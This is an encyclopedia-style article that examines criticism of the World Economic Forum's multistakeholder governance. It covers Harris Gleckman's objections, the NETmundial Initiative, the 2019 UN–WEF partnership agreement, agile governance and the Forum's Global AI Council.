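# Criticism of the World Economic Forum's multistakeholder approach to AI governance

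## The Forum's 2010 plan for global governance and Gleckman's objections (2009–2018)

The World Economic Forum (the Forum, or WEF) is a private, not-for-profit foundation under Swiss law, best known for its meeting of politicians and executives each January in Davos. Klaus Schwab, a professor of business policy in Geneva, founded it in 1971 to help European companies catch up with American management. It now works all year on subjects from health to cybersecurity. Its work on artificial intelligence (AI) includes running a Centre for AI Excellence and writing guidance on how to govern AI. It calls its method multistakeholder, meaning that companies, governments, academics and civil society (organisations outside government and business, such as campaign groups and unions) work out answers together.

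Critics object that the Forum's multistakeholder approach gives companies an unelected role in governing and relies on voluntary promises where there should be binding rules. Harris Gleckman, a former UN official, developed these objections before the Forum began its work on AI, in response to a plan for global governance that it published in 2010.

### Who pays for the Forum and who runs it

The Forum, which was neither created by treaty nor elected, has described itself as an international organisation. Switzerland recognised it in 2015 as an "other international body". The Austrian Parliament's briefing *Das Weltwirtschaftsforum* (2026) explains that this legal status gives the Forum certain privileges in Switzerland but does not make it an international organisation.

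Companies supply most of the Forum's money. It had a record 973 partners, according to its *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026). Its revenue in the year to June 2025 was 468.5 million Swiss francs, according to its *Annual Report 2024-2025*. Of that, 286.7 million (61%) came from partnership and membership fees, 39.6 million from fees for taking part in events, and 61.1 million from funds restricted to particular purposes. A briefing by the Austrian Parliament puts the basic annual fee for a member company at 42,500 francs, while higher-ranking partners pay about 250,000 or 500,000. The larger fees buy an active part in the Forum's initiatives, which matters more to this dispute than attending Davos. According to the briefing, many people doubt the Forum's independence for this reason. The briefing separately discusses conspiracy theories that inflate real meetings into a secret world government,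 for which there is no evidence.

A board of trustees heads the World Economic Forum. The Forum's list for 2024–2025 had 28 trustees, 15 of them listed as senior figures in companies, or 16 counting Al Gore, who chairs an investment firm. Others ran the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the World Trade Organization and the European Central Bank. The board also included a queen and a cellist, but no leader of a trade union or campaign group. By November 2026, six trustees had exceeded the Forum's nine-year limit, Bilanz reported in *Amtsdauer einiger Stiftungsräte des WEF widerspricht Regeln* (2026). One of them, Christine Lagarde, is to take over as chair, according to Bilanz's *EZB-Präsidentin Christine Lagarde ist neue WEF-Chefin* (2026).

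### Consultation, governance and capture

Much of the argument depends on the difference between multistakeholder consultation and multistakeholder governance, which the word "multistakeholder" blurs. Under multilateralism, governments decide among themselves by agreed rules of voting and representation, as they do in the UN General Assembly. In multistakeholder consultation, companies, campaigners and experts advise or lobby governments, which then decide in the same way. The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio worked like this, with nine recognised groups of non-state participants. In multistakeholder governance, the mixed group itself sets the policy or standard, or runs the programme. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, is an example. Multistakeholderism, a term Gleckman uses critically, is the view that such groups should be a regular part of global governance.

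The usual charge against the Forum is corporate capture, which can mean at least two things. In the weak sense, companies have privileged access to a process and can shape its agenda. Fee schedules and guest lists can establish this. In the strong sense, companies get a government or UN body to do something it would not otherwise have done, to their benefit and at the public's expense. Establishing this requires a particular decision and some reason to think it would have gone differently without the companies' influence.

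### The Global Redesign Initiative

In 2009, soon after the financial crisis, the Forum convened experts to design a new system of global governance, a project it called the Global Redesign Initiative. Schwab ran it with vice-chairman Mark Malloch-Brown and managing director Richard Samans. Qatar helped fund it, according to the researcher David Sogge in openDemocracy's *Not everybody's business*. Over 18 months, 40 "Global Agenda Councils" and a set of industry bodies wrote proposals on subjects ranging from chronic disease to ocean governance. The Forum published the result in 2010 as *Everybody's Business*, a report of about 600 pages.

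Accounts differ on how many people took part. Gleckman consistently gives about 700, counting the experts who worked in the thematic groups. His figure is the better documented, since he published a demographic breakdown of these experts. Sogge writes that the project "enlisted" 1,200 experts in thematic consultations. He may be counting a wider group, but he does not explain the number.

The report's first step was to redefine the international system. Under the new definition, which Gleckman (2016) quotes in *Multi-stakeholder Governance*, intergovernmental institutions and law would be "a core, but not the sole and sometimes not the most crucial, component". Groups of companies, willing governments and civil society bodies would no longer wait for universal agreement before acting on a problem. The project's directors complained that such partnerships still played an "incremental, even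 experimental" role and wanted them to play a systematic one.

Gleckman had earlier set out what the plan would change at the UN in the Carnegie Council's *WEF Proposes a Public-Private United "Nations"* (2013). The G20 group of large economies would become a permanent institution and brief the UN's Economic and Social Council every year. Companies and other non-state bodies would hold parallel sessions during the annual meetings of the UN agencies for health, for education and culture, and for food. Some topics would move off the UN's agenda to "coalitions of the willing and able". UN staff would host or join mixed groups, and companies would consider paying for UN projects that suited their long-term interests.

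The same report also called for more intergovernmental law and stronger mandates for intergovernmental institutions, which the Forum's defenders can cite in its favor. Gleckman searched the detailed recommendations, about 500 pages, for proposals that would deliver this. He found one new legal framework (an Interpol for the oceans), one enlarged mandate (the IMF's), and nothing to strengthen the UN itself except bringing in non-state participants. This is among the most useful evidence in his early writing because anyone with the report can check it. It suggests that the drafters put more effort into other proposals, but it does not prove that the Forum wanted to replace the UN.

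### Gleckman's case

Gleckman worked for the UN for about 20 years. He headed the environmental unit of its Centre on Transnational Corporations and later the New York office of its trade and development body, UNCTAD. He therefore knew the UN's procedures from the inside, but he had also worked for the institution that the plan would have demoted. He learned of the Forum's report only through a former colleague's chance remark. In 2012 the University of Massachusetts Boston published his critical guide to the report. He followed it with the 2016 essay and a 2018 book. He also wrote Wikipedia's article on multistakeholder governance, according to his biographical note on the blog of Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, so that article is not an independent second opinion.

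Gleckman's argument begins with the management theory on which Schwab founded the Forum in 1971. Schwab held that a company's managers should serve all its stakeholders as their trustee. A diagram in the Forum's official history puts the company in the middle, with the stakeholders around it: owners, creditors, customers, suppliers, "collaborators", the national economy, and "government and society" as a single item. Gleckman concludes from this theory, which does not mention democracy, that the corporation is at the centre, the other parties do not have equal roles, and most of those who count have commercial ties to the company.

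This is fair as intellectual history but rather thin as evidence about the 2010 plan, though Gleckman's case does not depend on the diagram. Schwab was writing about how to run an engineering firm, so the firm was bound to be at the center. "Collaborators" is probably a translation of the German *Mitarbeiter*, which means employees. *Discreet Power*, Garsten and Sörbom's ethnography of the Forum, describes a model that included trade unions and local communities from early on and widened as the Forum grew.

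The Forum's 2010 plan needs nobody's permission. A treaty has to be negotiated, signed and usually approved by a parliament, whereas a multistakeholder group can declare that it will take the lead on a problem and begin. Governments may then defer to the group, recognise it in practice, or make its results legal afterwards. Almost none of the proposals required a vote by any UN body, so in Gleckman's view the transition "can just happen". Parts of the 2010 report could take effect without governments agreeing to it, and the example critics cite most often is the UN Secretariat's 2019 partnership agreement with the Forum.

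Gleckman also objects that participation is voluntary. Participants in a multistakeholder group choose whether to join, what to support and when to leave, whereas a state that has ratified a treaty has obligations whether or not they still suit it. He calls opting in and out the essential component of the Forum's approach. He argues that those who would have behaved well anyway sign up, while those who profit from the present arrangement stay outside, where the group cannot sanction them.

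### Eight questions for the Forum's councils

From this, Gleckman derives eight questions to ask of any multistakeholder group that claims to govern. They are easiest to understand when applied to a real case, and the Forum's own councils are the obvious example.

1. Which categories of participant belong, and which stay out? At the UN the answer is states. The Forum's councils drew on business, universities, government, civil society, religion and entertainment, which is a broad mix with no rule behind it. Gleckman expects sponsors to leave out the people whom the likely outcome would hurt.

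2. What offsets the differences in power? The UN has slowly built partial protections for weak states. Gleckman finds no equivalent for mixed groups, and he thinks that devising one would take decades. In a sample of participants at Forum meetings of all kinds from 2011 to 2013, Garsten and Sörbom counted 41% from business, 16% senior public officials, 16% from non-governmental organisations and 13% academics.

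3. Who picks the organisations and people? The Forum's secretariat does. By 2014–2016 it was filling 69 councils, six "meta-councils" and 11 regional ones. The official in charge told Garsten and Sörbom that nobody got in uninvited, and gave as an example the president of Mexico, who had asked.

4. What minimum standards must they meet? Gleckman suggests conformity with the UN Charter and no pending indictment. The Forum does vet its invitees, checking expertise, credentials and integrity in a process that may take a year. It also writes the criteria.

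5. Who defines the problem? Governments haggle over wording for months because the definition steers the result. The convener of a mixed group can settle the matter at the start, and can frame the issue so that a market solution looks best.

6. Where does the money come from, and where does it go? For the councils it comes out of the Forum's budget, and so mostly from companies. Who would pay to carry out their recommendations is usually open.

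7. How does the group decide? There is no recognised standard. Gleckman writes that the councils' agendas are not public, "let alone the outcomes". That second part goes too far for the 2010 project, whose proposals fill a very long published report, but the meetings themselves took place behind closed doors.

8. What do participants owe to anyone outside? Nothing that anyone could enforce. They attend as individuals, according to Garsten and Sörbom, and do not represent their governments or firms. Nobody has to report back to a constituency.

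The Forum or the companies that fund it choose the participants, frame the problem and pay for the work. That is capture in the weak sense, and the evidence for it is good. But participants who represent nobody are not only unaccountable but also unable to commit anybody. By Gleckman's own distinction, a council that writes proposals and hopes governments will read them looks more like a lobby than a government. It becomes more than a lobby only when those with real authority adopt its proposals, and his essay contains little about how often that happened.

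The case study printed with Gleckman's essay is intended as an example. In it, Flavio Valente, of the food-rights organisation FIAN International, describes how nutrition policy moved from UN committees to a mixed initiative called Scaling Up Nutrition, which had 123 businesses as members, while the World Bank, UNICEF and rich governments withdrew from the UN's own Standing Committee on Nutrition. If his account is right, a public body lost influence to a group that companies had joined. But Valente also traces the initiative to a World Bank idea and to the Gates Foundation, so the Forum's plan seems more likely to have accompanied the shift than to have caused it. He adds that companies tried and failed to increase their seats on an advisory group to the UN's food security committee from one to four.

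By 2018 Gleckman had expanded the eight questions to thirteen, adding, among others, one about how a group settles its disputes. *Multistakeholderism* offers them to civil society organisations as a check to run before accepting an invitation. The figure behind most of the problems, which the article calls the "convener", takes over the gatekeeping that states do in the multilateral system. The convener chooses the categories of participants and leads in choosing who fills them, so the answers to most of the other questions depend on the convener.

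### Four remedies

Gleckman lists four ways to bring mixed groups under control. Governments could bar multinational companies from global policy-making, and he cites the World Health Organization's tobacco convention as a precedent. They could rebuild the UN so that its economic, social and environmental decisions bind states as Security Council decisions do. They could replace the UN with a new institution that gives companies and civil society a legal place, in a proper balance with each other. Or they could write a new Vienna Convention, a treaty setting rules for how mixed groups may operate as an adjunct to the multilateral system.

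Two of these four proposals, barring companies and giving them legal standing, are opposites, so a critic who could accept either is objecting less to the presence of companies than to the absence of rules. The Vienna Convention is the most modest of the four and would directly answer most of Gleckman's eight questions. All four depend on governments acting together, which is a difficulty because Gleckman himself complained in 2018 that the UN's member governments had largely given up even trying to govern globalisation.

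### How well the case stands up

One reply to these objections is that the Forum has no power to take control. Garsten and Sörbom spent four years, on and off, following it around the world, often uninvited. They concluded that its authority is fragile because it has no legal mandate and must repeatedly win recognition. It does this through what they call seduction, by offering people status, exclusivity and the pleasure of being among the chosen. The head of a business association told them in Davos that the Forum was "not a locus for decision making" but an "idea distributor". An academic who had sat on its councils for five years said that he never knew what, if anything, they were achieving.

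Garsten and Sörbom do not think this clears the Forum. They call the result "discretionary governance", meaning influence that the Forum and its members use at their own judgment and outside the usual democratic controls. They argue that this soft influence works because people who have come to want what the Forum wants do not need orders. Their account supports Gleckman on access and agenda-setting, but it counts against seeing the Forum as a future world government. Their evidence is limited, because guards kept them out of the council sessions in Dubai and much of what they know about the councils is what they picked up in corridors and interviews.

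The World Economic Forum argues in its latest annual report that today's problems are "too complex and fast-moving" for any one organisation, country or sector. Gleckman partly agrees. He grants that the victors of 1945 gave themselves special seats in the Security Council and extra votes in the IMF and the World Bank, and in 2013 he complained that the UN's reform debates offered nothing that would help with the next financial crisis. When the journalist Lynn Fries asked whether he shared the Forum's view that the world needs a new form of governance, he said yes and added that multinationals already set many global rules by themselves (Fries 2019). But he rejects the Forum's solution. He told Fries that speed is no test of democracy and that very little research shows multistakeholder groups to be effective.

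Gleckman acknowledges that some multistakeholder groups have done well. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria raised a great deal of new money, the Forest Stewardship Council changed a significant part of the timber trade, and the Kimberley Process "solved" its original problem with diamonds from war zones. The quotation marks are his, and he notes a drawback in each case: the Global Fund weakened the World Health Organization's standing, the Forest Stewardship Council has struggled to sustain its governance, and Kimberley's members are bitterly divided. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with a general case against multistakeholder groups. They fit better with a claim he could defend more easily, that such groups vary greatly and nobody had written the rules to tell the good ones from the bad.

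Gleckman's diagnosis has held up better than his forecast, which presented multistakeholder governance as a bid to become the next world system. Taggart and Abraham (2023), in *Norm dynamics in a post-hegemonic world*, studied its spread in sustainable development, internet policy and finance. They agree with him that it advances the power of Northern states and companies, but they find that powerful Southern states resist it, and they think it unlikely to displace bargaining between governments. Governments seem to keep control of a subject when they care enough about it.

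Gleckman told Fries that technologies such as the internet, nanotechnology and geoengineering were slipping out of national control and needed some form of global governance that did not yet exist. The Forum agreed that this gap existed and was already working to fill it.

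## The Forum's internet initiative and its agreement with the United Nations (2014–2023)

The Forum had an early chance to put its ideas into practice in internet governance. In April 2014, after Edward Snowden had disclosed mass surveillance by the US government, Brazil hosted NETmundial, a conference on internet governance. On 6 November the Forum launched the NETmundial Initiative to act on the conference's principles, together with ICANN (the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names) and CGI.br (Brazil's internet steering committee). They proposed a website where people with an internet problem could find others with the expertise or money to solve it, and a coordination council to promote the work. Richard Samans, who had helped direct the Forum's 2010 redesign project, sat on the committee that set up the initiative.

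### A council with permanent seats

The council caused most of the trouble. It was to have 25 seats, 20 of them open to nomination. The three organisers planned to keep one permanent seat each, according to Domain Incite, a trade news site. They offered the other two to the internet's technical bodies and to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual discussion meeting under the UN. The Register compared the council to the UN Security Council in the headline of *ICANN and co U-turn on permanent seats for 'net 'UN Security Council'* (2014).

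On 16 November, the Internet Society, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, refused to join the initiative. The Internet Society (2014) held that no single global platform could govern every internet issue. Its board also doubted that the organisers' process was bottom-up, open, transparent, accountable or multistakeholder. On 4 December, the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee of engineers that looks after the internet's technical design, also refused. The IAB (2014) liked the idea of the website but feared that a "highly structured" council would discourage wide participation. The International Chamber of Commerce opposed the initiative "as established, conceived, and structured", according to Domaining Africa's *Double hammer blow to ICANN and pals' internet power grab bid*.

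In late November, CGI.br's board members had defended the plan in the *Public Declaration on the NETmundial Initiative* (2014), writing that the initiative was still taking shape and that civil society groups would choose their own council members. A week later, the organisers conceded the point about seats. CGI.br's *Further clarifications on the NETmundial Initiative for discussions in the MAG* (2014) promised that none of them would have a permanent seat, that the initiative would not replace any existing forum, and that its working groups would make no decisions. Domaining Africa reported that the Internet Society's president called this a step forward but still questioned the need for a council, how its members were chosen and who paid.

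The concession was also smaller than it sounded. The NETmundial Initiative (2015) announced that each organiser would still have a seat on the first council, for a term of 18 months. There was no second term, as the council's mandate and the founders' support both expired on 30 June 2016, according to CircleID (2016), an internet policy site. CircleID gave a reason unrelated to the seats: the initiative had been a fallback in case governments rejected the multistakeholder model for the internet, and all 193 UN member states had since supported that model.

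These refusals are good evidence because they came from people who believe in multistakeholder governance. They objected to conveners who had given themselves seats, the kind of fault Gleckman's eight questions are meant to identify. But the episode also suggests that the Forum cannot simply declare itself in charge, since it needed the cooperation of established bodies and did not get it. The Forum was also not clearly the leader. The Register named ICANN's chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, as the main driver, and CGI.br described the Forum as supporting the two initiators. According to a commentary on an LSE blog, the initiative's political impact was marginal, and it mattered mainly for exposing the "hidden perils of multistakeholderism".

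### The 2019 agreement with the UN

The Forum's next partner, the United Nations, had far more authority. On 13 June 2019, Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed and the Forum's president, Børge Brende, signed a Strategic Partnership Framework in the presence of Secretary-General António Guterres and Schwab. The framework was meant to speed up the 2030 Agenda, the plan containing the 17 Sustainable Development Goals that governments adopted in 2015.

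The framework covers six areas:

- **Finance:** directing more investment towards the goals.
- **Climate:** obtaining public promises from companies to become carbon neutral by 2050.
- **Health:** supporting universal health coverage and work on threats such as antimicrobial resistance.
- **Digital cooperation:** helping to "meet the needs of the Fourth Industrial Revolution", Schwab's name for the present wave of digital, physical and biological technologies, AI among them.
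- **Gender equality:** promoting equal pay and women's participation in decisions.
- **Education and skills:** preparing people for a changing labour market, including by integrating AI in education.

The digital clause is the shortest of the six and the most relevant to AI. Under it, the UN and the Forum would seek to advance "global analysis, dialogue and standards for digital governance and digital inclusiveness". The Forum already did analysis and dialogue. Setting standards is closer to governing, but the clause does not specify who would write or adopt them, or whether anyone would have to follow them.

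The practical commitments are mostly about meetings and publicity. The Forum would invite the Secretary-General to give a keynote speech at Davos, and invite the Deputy Secretary-General and agency heads to its other meetings. The UN would consider connecting its resident coordinators, who lead its work in each country, with local hubs of the Global Shapers, the Forum's network of young people. Each side would promote the six areas through its communications channels, and the leaders would meet once a year to review progress. The framework is not legally binding, the partners can amend it at any time, and each pays its own costs.

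A UN spokesman announced the signing in the United Nations' *Noon briefing of 13 June 2019* (2019), and the World Economic Forum (2019) issued a press release with a link to the text. In a 2023 paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, Gleckman writes that the UN did not publish the document and that the Forum posted a PDF that nobody could download. He transcribed it, and within a week the PDF had gone. The opening of a surviving copy of *The United Nations-World Economic Forum Strategic Partnership Framework for the 2030 Agenda* matches his version. Gleckman adds that nobody submitted the agreement to the General Assembly for approval.

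Some early critics claimed that the agreement contained more than it does. The Transnational Institute's opinion piece *UN signs deal with Davos that threatens democratic principles*, published a week after the signing, presented the agreement as giving multinationals "an institutional home" inside the UN and committing Guterres to speak at Davos. The text creates no office or seat for companies, and Guterres could decline the invitation. Adams, Bissio and colleagues (2019), in *UN General Assembly Week of Summits*, wrote that Forum members would gain privileged access to local UN offices, but the closest passage in the agreement is about the Global Shapers. The opinion piece is more accurate about what the agreement omits. The finance section has nothing on tax avoidance, the education section is largely about jobs, and the climate section sets no emissions target before 2050.

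### The open letter

On 25 September 2019, campaigners released an open letter asking Guterres to terminate the agreement. FIAN International initiated the letter, according to *Corporate Capture of Global Governance* by ESCR-Net, a network of human rights groups. Gonzalo Berrón of the Transnational Institute, a network of activist scholars, was another key organiser. Counts of the signatories differ because the letter stayed open for signature. The first press release gave 240 organisations and 40 international networks, while ESCR-Net counted 289 organisations and 27 individuals. A later release, Baby Milk Action's *Hundreds of civil society organizations worldwide denounce World Economic Forum´s takeover*, gave a figure of more than 400 organisations, apparently in January 2020, as executives flew to Davos.

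The signatories made three main arguments against the agreement in their letter, which Common Dreams' *200+ Groups Denounce UN-WEF Agreement That Entrenches Corporate Interests* (2019) reproduces in full. Corporate leaders would become "whisper advisors" to the heads of UN departments, with private access that others lacked. The UN would tie its name to industries such as oil, arms and agribusiness that had caused or worsened the problems it was trying to solve. The agreement would also bring the world closer to the Forum's 2010 vision of replacing multilateralism with multistakeholderism. The signatories wanted public consultations with the communities most affected, and rules against conflicts of interest throughout the UN system. They sent copies of the letter to the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council and to the chair of the G77, the UN's main group of developing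 countries.

They also recognised that Guterres faced a hostile US government and falling public funding, but they told him that an alliance with companies would "destroy the UN system, not save it". Gleckman also sympathised with the motive when he spoke to Fries that November. He said that governments were underpaying the UN because they could not collect tax from multinationals, and complained that only about two people at the UN worked on supporting civil society organisations.

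The UN and the Forum had already defended the agreement at the signing. Guterres described the framework as "rooted in UN norms and values" and called the private sector's role invaluable. The Forum said the drafters had started by mapping the two institutions' existing joint work. The text is a better answer to the charge of a takeover than either statement, because it has no legal force, leaves each side's mandate intact, and gives the Forum no vote. None of this resolves the complaint about procedure, since Guterres could have asked governments first.

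The letter is persuasive if corporate capture means only privileged access. A standing annual meeting with the UN's leadership is valuable, and small farmers' groups do not get one. To show capture in the stronger sense of influence over decisions, the signatories would have needed to identify a decision that the UN made differently because of the agreement. Their nearest example, corporate interference in talks on a treaty about business and human rights, did not depend on the agreement.

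### Whether the agreement changed anything

In July 2019 Inter Press Service (2019) described the partnership announcement as "a broad statement of intent with few details". It quoted Stephen Browne, who had worked in the UN's development system for more than 30 years and doubted that such partnerships did much good. He argued that the UN entered them as though they were desirable in themselves, and that nobody had rigorously evaluated whether they added value or even raised extra money.

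Frameworks of this kind were also fairly ordinary. UN News (2018) reported that the UN had signed one of the same name with the World Bank in May 2018. The Forum signed another with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in January 2020, according to Modern Diplomacy's *World Economic Forum and OECD Sign Strategic Partnership Framework* (2020). But governments own the World Bank, whereas the Forum gets most of its money from companies. For a private foundation, the UN's recognition may have been the most valuable part of the agreement.

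The campaign does not appear to have ended the partnership. In CETIM's later *Open Letter*, civil society groups wrote that the partnership "looks strong" and named the 2021 UN Food Systems Summit as one of its outcomes. That link is doubtful because food is not among the agreement's six areas, although the partners may consult on other subjects. The annual reviews would be the best evidence of what the agreement achieved, but it does not require anyone to publish them. On the available evidence, the agreement made an existing relationship more formal, but it is unclear how much it added.

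### The Great Reset

None of this criticism depends on the conspiracy theories that spread about the Forum in 2020. That June, Schwab and the then Prince Charles launched the Great Reset, a public campaign for rebuilding economies after the COVID-19 pandemic. Conspiracy theorists claimed that a global elite had planned the pandemic, or was using it, to abolish private property and impose a world government. They often cited the phrase "you'll own nothing and be happy". Adrian Monck, then a managing director of the Forum, replied in 2022 that the phrase went back to an essay by the Danish politician Ida Auken, which imagined life in 2030 to provoke debate, and that an anonymous antisemitic post had helped turn it into a supposed plan. Gleckman and the signatories of the open letter were objecting to a published report and a signed agreement, so readers can check their claims against the texts.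 Some of those claims are exaggerated.

### Gleckman's six challenges

Gleckman had earlier raised questions about individual groups, and in his 2023 paper he warns developing countries about the whole system. By his count, ten of the 31 organisations whose heads sit on the UN's coordinating board worked with multistakeholder bodies. He sets out six challenges that such bodies pose to multilateralism.

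He begins with sovereignty. In the General Assembly each state has one vote, but in a multistakeholder group an ambassador is one stakeholder among many. Companies are free to leave the group, and when they do, states still have the legal responsibility. He also objects to companies governing new technologies, including AI, with little or no state involvement.

The next challenge is the outsourcing of global governance. His most concrete example is COVAX, the scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines. It fits his description of authority leaving an intergovernmental body without a decision by that body, because the head of the World Health Organization never submitted the arrangement to the World Health Assembly, where member states vote. But governments provided more than 75% of COVAX's initial funding, so companies are hardly the only ones to blame.

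Third, he argues that accountability and trust decline. UN staff may join a group as representatives of "the UN" without instructions from governments or a duty to report back, which is a real gap in accountability. His claim about trust is harder to support, because distrust of the UN has many causes and he does not separate them.

Fourth, rich governments can shift their obligations to companies. They have long had a target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, and the prospect of trillions in private money makes it easier for them to miss that target. An investment that sends its profits home is different from a grant, but Gleckman points out that there is no agreed definition of which corporate flows count as development support.

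Fifth, policy narrows to whatever offers a commercial return. Gleckman's example is Sustainable Energy for All, a body in the Secretary-General's office that, he writes, dropped the word "affordable" from the UN's energy goal. But Ban Ki-moon launched the initiative in 2011, four years before governments adopted the goal, which weakens the example. Gleckman also asks readers to picture corporate activity and public need as two overlapping circles. If a quarter of each overlaps, he reasons, the other three-quarters of business activity is probably "antithetical" to the goal. That does not follow, because much of that activity may be unrelated to the goal.

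The last challenge, a small one next to the others, is to diplomatic language. Calling everyone a stakeholder hides the difference between a government with legal duties and a company with an interest, and makes it easier to treat taking part in discussions as a right to decide. In the 39-page closing statement of a 2022 UN forum on the goals, he found "stakeholder" 22 times and "citizen" three times.

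Among other remedies, Gleckman proposes requiring the Secretary-General to seek governments' approval for agreements with multistakeholder groups. If such a rule had covered the Forum in 2019, it would have dealt with the strongest complaint about the agreement without banning cooperation with companies.

Developing countries had by then won a procedural dispute of their own. In his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres proposed a "high-level, multi-stakeholder" Summit of the Future for September 2023. According to Gleckman, the leaders of the G77 and China in New York told Guterres that the General Assembly and its president should lead the planning. They also wanted more time and objected to a clash with a summit on the Sustainable Development Goals. UN officials and later resolutions described the Summit of the Future as multilateral, and it moved to September 2024. Gleckman's account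 of the private meeting rests on his interview with one G77 ambassador. If it is right, governments took control because they objected while the summit was still a proposal, which they had no chance to do with the 2019 agreement.

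## The Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution and its first AI frameworks (2016–2022)

The Forum's work on AI governance grew out of Klaus Schwab's book *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016), which argued that AI, biotechnology and other new technologies were causing a break with the past as large as those caused by steam, electricity and microelectronics. In *Constructing business authority in global governance*, Calmettes and Pfister (2025) report that the book has been cited around 23,000 times and translated into 30 languages. They also cite economists of innovation who doubt that a fourth revolution is happening, because the third, digital one may still be under way. The dispute matters for governance because existing institutions probably cannot cope with a break as sharp as the one Schwab described, so somebody would have to design new ones, while a smaller change may only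 require more staff and better training for legislatures and regulators.

In 2017 the Forum opened the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (since renamed) in San Francisco. The Centre expanded to China, India and Japan in 2018, and affiliates opened in Colombia and the United Arab Emirates in early 2019. By May 2019, five of the G7 countries and more than 100 organisations were official partners, according to the World Economic Forum (2019). Across this network, companies, officials and other experts draft a policy framework, a government tries it out, and the network then offers it to other countries.

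The Forum had an early success with drones. In 2017 Rwanda began writing rules that let companies test new unmanned aircraft if they could prove that they met minimum safety requirements, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Technology Governance* (2019). *How can policy keep pace with the Fourth Industrial Revolution?* (Broekaert and Espinel, 2018) explained that the rules took account of a drone's mission as well as its physical specifications. The Forum helped to write the rules and was soon promoting them elsewhere in Africa and in Asia. These were government regulations, so the Forum's method does not always end in voluntary guidance. The Forum's role was formally consultative, since Rwanda made the decisions, but helping to write the text gave it more influence than commenting on it would have.

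### Agile governance

The Forum set out the theory behind this method in a 2018 white paper, *Agile Governance*, which defines its subject as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking" and adds that "policy development is no longer limited to governments". According to the paper, governments and other institutions that have traditionally shaped technology's effects on society are struggling to keep up with technology.

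In January 2018, two of the Forum's allies, Nicholas Davis and Nima Elmi, the Centre's head of government affairs, wrote in *How governance is changing in the 4IR* that it was "in some ways unfair" to call governments slow. They reasoned that the consequences of a new technology are hard for anyone to foresee, and that a government may consist of hundreds of agencies serving a whole population. They nevertheless concluded that systems that treat the public sector as the main maker and enforcer of rules seem outdated (Elmi and Davis, 2018).

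"Agile" is a term from software development, where programmers release a product in small steps and correct it as they go. The Forum applied the idea to government in a 2015 paper by its council on software and society. *From Reactive Policy to Agile Governance*, by Mergenthale, Landale and Guthrie, reproduces the four preferences the council recommended: outcomes over rules, responding to change over following a plan, participation over control, and self-organisation over centralisation. The council's chair was Victoria Espinel, who headed BSA, a trade group for software companies, and co-wrote the 2018 article that praised Rwanda's drone rules. An industry lobbyist therefore led an early attempt to define the idea. That does not make the idea wrong, but the analogy with software is weak in one respect. Citizens cannot opt out of a bad rule, or of the harm that follows when there is no rule,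 in the way that customers can usually stop using a bad program.

The white paper's tools are fairly conventional. Urenio Watch (2018) lists policy labs, policy prototypes, collaboration between regulators and innovators, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision before the full rules apply. The paper's ideas about authority are more contentious. According to a summary that the World Economic Forum published in 2019, reformers can either work around existing structures or change "who makes decisions" and create "new sources of authority". The Forum conceded that few groups, if any, had managed the more radical course.

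Broekaert and Espinel suggested that the new authorities might take the form of industry self-regulation, with governments acting as "super-regulators" that authorise private standard-setting bodies and judge whether they meet public targets. Where a technology was too new for standards, industry leaders could commit to ethical principles. They also approved of countries that use best practices "in lieu of regulation", citing US guidance on cybersecurity. The article carried a disclaimer that its views were the authors' own, but it used the Forum's definition of agile governance word for word.

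Legislatures have a modest role in this approach. Laws "cannot – and should not – be frequently revisited", according to the World Economic Forum's *These 10 tips for tech regulators will drive innovation* (2020), so regulators should fill the gaps with guidance and industry standards. The article's model was a British code of practice for testing self-driving cars, which spared Parliament repeated changes to the law. A World Economic Forum (2019) article still advised officials to ask whether existing laws cover a new technology or whether it needs legislation. The 2019 white paper mentions review periods and sunset clauses, which make a law lapse unless lawmakers renew it.

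Many democracies handle technical subjects in roughly this way: a parliament passes a broad act and an agency fills in the details. But an agency answers to ministers and courts, unlike an industry body, which answers mainly to its members. Whether agile governance is a sensible division of labour or a transfer of power depends a good deal on which of them writes the details, and the Forum's texts allow for either.

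The Forum insisted that agile governance, "in its ideal form", does not give up rigour or representativeness for speed. It argued that involving more stakeholders could make policy more inclusive, which leaves open Gleckman's question of who picks those stakeholders.

### How slow is the law?

Everyone in this dispute seems to accept that law lags behind technology, but the evidence for this is somewhat indirect. Brookings' *A blueprint for technology governance in the post-pandemic world* cites a 2017 Deloitte analysis, which found that 67% of the sections in the US Code of Federal Regulations had never been edited, and a 2018 OECD review, which found that countries fail to check systematically whether their rules work.

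An unedited rule may be obsolete, or it may still be fine. The Code contains rules that federal agencies wrote, not acts of Congress, so Deloitte's figure is weak evidence that legislatures are slow. It does support the narrower claim that regulators seldom revisit their own rules. The World Economic Forum's *Agile Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020) addressed this habit by urging regulators to replace "regulate-and-forget" with "adapt-and-learn".

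Several governments signed an agreement on emerging technology that came out of the Forum's project on agile regulation, according to Design and Build UK's *Nations Sign First Agreement to Unlock Potential of Emerging Tech*. At the same time, the OECD began drafting principles on rule-making for its 37 member states. The Forum has kept building on the idea, most recently through a regulatory platform launched with the cabinet secretariat of the United Arab Emirates (World Economic Forum, 2025). The agreement is better evidence of the Forum's influence than anything the critics had in 2010, because governments signed it. It also shows that the influence worked through governments that were free to refuse.

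### The AI Council and the AI Action Alliance

In May 2019 the Forum set up six councils on new technologies, including the Global AI Council. The councils' 200-plus members were to write policy guidance, share experience between countries and advise the Centre's network on its pilots. Richard Samans, a director of the 2010 redesign project, presented the councils as a "bottom-up, societally-focused approach". In his next sentence he called their work "high-level, strategic dialogue", which seems more accurate.

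The AI council's co-chairs were Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. Of the 14 chairs the World Economic Forum named for the six councils, seven worked for companies, four for governments or intergovernmental bodies, and three for medical, research or campaigning organisations. The AI council was the only one whose chairs all came from companies. Chairs do not dictate what a council concludes, but Gleckman's question about who defines the problem is relevant when the president of Microsoft helps decide which gaps in AI governance need filling.

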